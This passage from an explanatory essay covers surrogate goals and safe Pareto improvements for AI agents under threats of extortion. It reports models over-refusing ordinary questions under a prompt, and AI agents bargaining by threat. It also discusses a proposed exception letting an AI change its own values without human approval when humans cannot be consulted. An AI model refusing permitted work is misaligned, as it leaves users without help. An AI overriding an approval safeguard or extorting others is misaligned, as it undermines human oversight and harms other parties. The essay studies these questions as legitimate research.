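| Fine-tuning | Best | 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left responses to real threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The prompt had worse side effects. With it, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some ability tests, mainly because it refused more questions. GPT-4 scored about as well as before on the ability tests but refused far more often in a separate test of its opinions. In the three-step procedure, GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

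The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects. However, the models they name are old. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published the paper. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, so the ranking of the methods may no longer hold.

The experiment also didn't include a threatener choosing between the two kinds of threat. It shows that a model can be nearly as willing to give in to one as to the other, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might answer hostile adverts with its own campaign. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

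### Threats that still aim at the real goal

A threatener may know things that make the original threat more attractive. If A has secretly found a way to wipe the archive at a cost of only 2, it earns 10.8 on average by threatening to do so, compared with 9 by threatening to waste 5 units of computing time. B could make the surrogate threat more profitable, but it wouldn't know how much more profitable it needed to be. As Baumann notes, a larger concession deflects more threats but weakens B's bargaining position.

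A threatener might also target both goals at once to make its threat as frightening as possible. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing platinum spheres, where a larger sphere is always worse. Someone who wanted to raise the stakes could then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. A surrogate goal wouldn't help against an agent that wants the real harm for its own sake. For example, if A enjoys wiping archives, it would get less satisfaction from wasting computing time.

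The problem becomes harder when several people care about the same thing. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her whole family, but a threat to make a platinum sphere puts pressure only on her. Unless her relatives adopt the same surrogate goal, the threatener may prefer to threaten her life. But sharing a goal too widely could expose people to threats that would not otherwise have affected them. Baumann thinks the agents would need surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their original ones, and he sees no obvious way to coordinate this.

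The surrogate goal must also last. Once Alice cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal, or to remove it so that nobody can exploit it. She would therefore have to commit to keeping it. An updateless agent could avoid this problem by following a policy of treating surrogate threats as real without changing its values.

### Tougher bargaining when conflict is cheap

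As in the earlier 60–40 game, agents take more risks when conflict does them less harm. Without a fallback, the meeting example has an equilibrium in which each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot three quarters of the time, and each owner gets 0.75 on average. With slot 3 as the fallback, insisting brings 3 if the other assistant yields and 1 if it doesn't, while yielding always brings 1. Both assistants therefore insist every time, and each owner gets 1. This is better than 0.75, but if one assistant would otherwise have yielded out of habit, the fallback reduces the owners' combined total from 4 to 2.

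A safe Pareto improvement is safe only relative to a given set of original strategies. If people choose tougher strategies because they expect the improvement to protect them, everyone is no longer guaranteed to gain. Vojtěch Kovařík's main objection to surrogate goals is that the usual framing is unrealistic. In the simplest models, how the agent bargains is fixed, but a developer who plans to add a surrogate goal can also choose how the agent bargains.

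For example, B's owner might have B give in 10 per cent of the time instead of 40, expecting executed threats to be harmless. If A ignores the surrogate goal and threatens the archive anyway, B loses 93 on average instead of 72.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that could prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the safe Pareto improvement. Foreknowledge independence also requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. An agent that always demands 60 per cent satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that the other side would refuse. The Center hasn't settled whether the second condition is necessary. It would be much harder to verify, because it could apply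 to years of decisions by the people who built the agent.

Oesterheld has pointed out a separate gap in the justification, which is that a surrogate goal may improve on an agent's default strategy without being the best alternative to it. In the archive example, the surrogate goal reduces B's average loss from 72 to 12, but a policy of refusal that A could see in advance might reduce it to zero. The justification doesn't explain why B should adopt the surrogate goal instead of that policy.

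DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding improvements that work with any set of original programs. Oesterheld also discusses having an agent adopt the surrogate goal first and consider other commitments afterwards. B could then still choose to refuse threats. This order has another advantage, because an agent that already cares about the surrogate goal has something to lose when it takes a hard line. Baumann adds that if threateners tried to punish B for refusing, they might target the surrogate goal. These points weaken the case for skipping the surrogate goal, but they don't show that every agent would prefer it.

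### How early choices could rule it out

If agents have to adopt surrogate goals before making other commitments, those that hurry to commit could lose the chance to use them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 research agenda distinguishes two ways this could happen. Agents might lose the incentive to agree to a safe Pareto improvement, for example because one has already fixed its demands. Or they might still want one but be unable to carry it out.

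As an example of the second, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This safeguard is sensible, but if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult humans. But the AI would have to judge whether both conditions applied, so developers would have to weigh the small chance of needing the exception against the risk of misuse.

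The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but it isn't certain enough to ignore the risk that they won't. It plans to look for cases where current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to start. The Center also warns that its efforts could backfire by making AIs delay useful commitments.

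### Surrogate goals and a ban

Surrogate goals leave extortion profitable. A still earns an average of 9 per threat, and Baumann acknowledges that malicious agents could become more powerful this way. A successful ban would prevent both the payments and the damage, but if it failed, targets could still suffer the full harm. Together, a ban could discourage threats and surrogate goals could make the remaining ones less harmful.

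A ban on threatening forbidden acts would encourage A to choose the harmless threat. Wiping B's archive is forbidden, but wasting one's own computing time isn't, so A would risk a penalty only for threatening to wipe the archive. A broader ban on extortion would cover both threats. The enforcer could still punish the harmless one less severely, much as Stigler's argument about marginal deterrence suggests.

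But protecting the archive could leave B open to threats against the surrogate goal. Once the enforcer stops at least 70 per cent of attempts to wipe archives, B has no reason to pay 30. But if its agent still treats wasted computing time as a loss of 100, A can extract the payment by threatening that instead. The agent would have to adjust the loss it assigns to wasted computing time to match the real danger to the archive. It would also have to ignore surrogate threats from agents that can't reach the archive, since almost anyone can carry out such threats.

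An enforcer could require developers to build agents that respond to surrogate threats as they do to real ones. It wouldn't have to decide how often agents should give in, because an agent that refused both kinds would also comply. The enforcer could help make surrogate goals credible by certifying agents' designs, and help developers coordinate by keeping a register of those goals. Inspectors could test agents with scenarios like those of Oesterheld and colleagues. A mandate would be hard to justify until someone shows that threateners switch to targeting surrogate goals.

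A surrogate goal for an AI agent should also be something that no human is likely to adopt. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books might work like surrogate goals for the success of a country or religion, though he calls this debatable. If they do, the drawings of Muhammad in Neyman's example show the danger, because people who have come to care deeply about a symbol don't regard an attack on it as harmless.

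The enforcer would need a surrogate goal only if it could make concessions. If its rules prevent it from granting exemptions, it will refuse both surrogate and real threats, so neither gives A any leverage. If it can grant exemptions, a surrogate goal might lead A to threaten to destroy its own property rather than to release a plague. Nobody would then die if the enforcer refused, but if it conceded, A would still be free to threaten everyone else. Surrogate goals may be more useful to the major powers, which can still amend the enforcer's rules.
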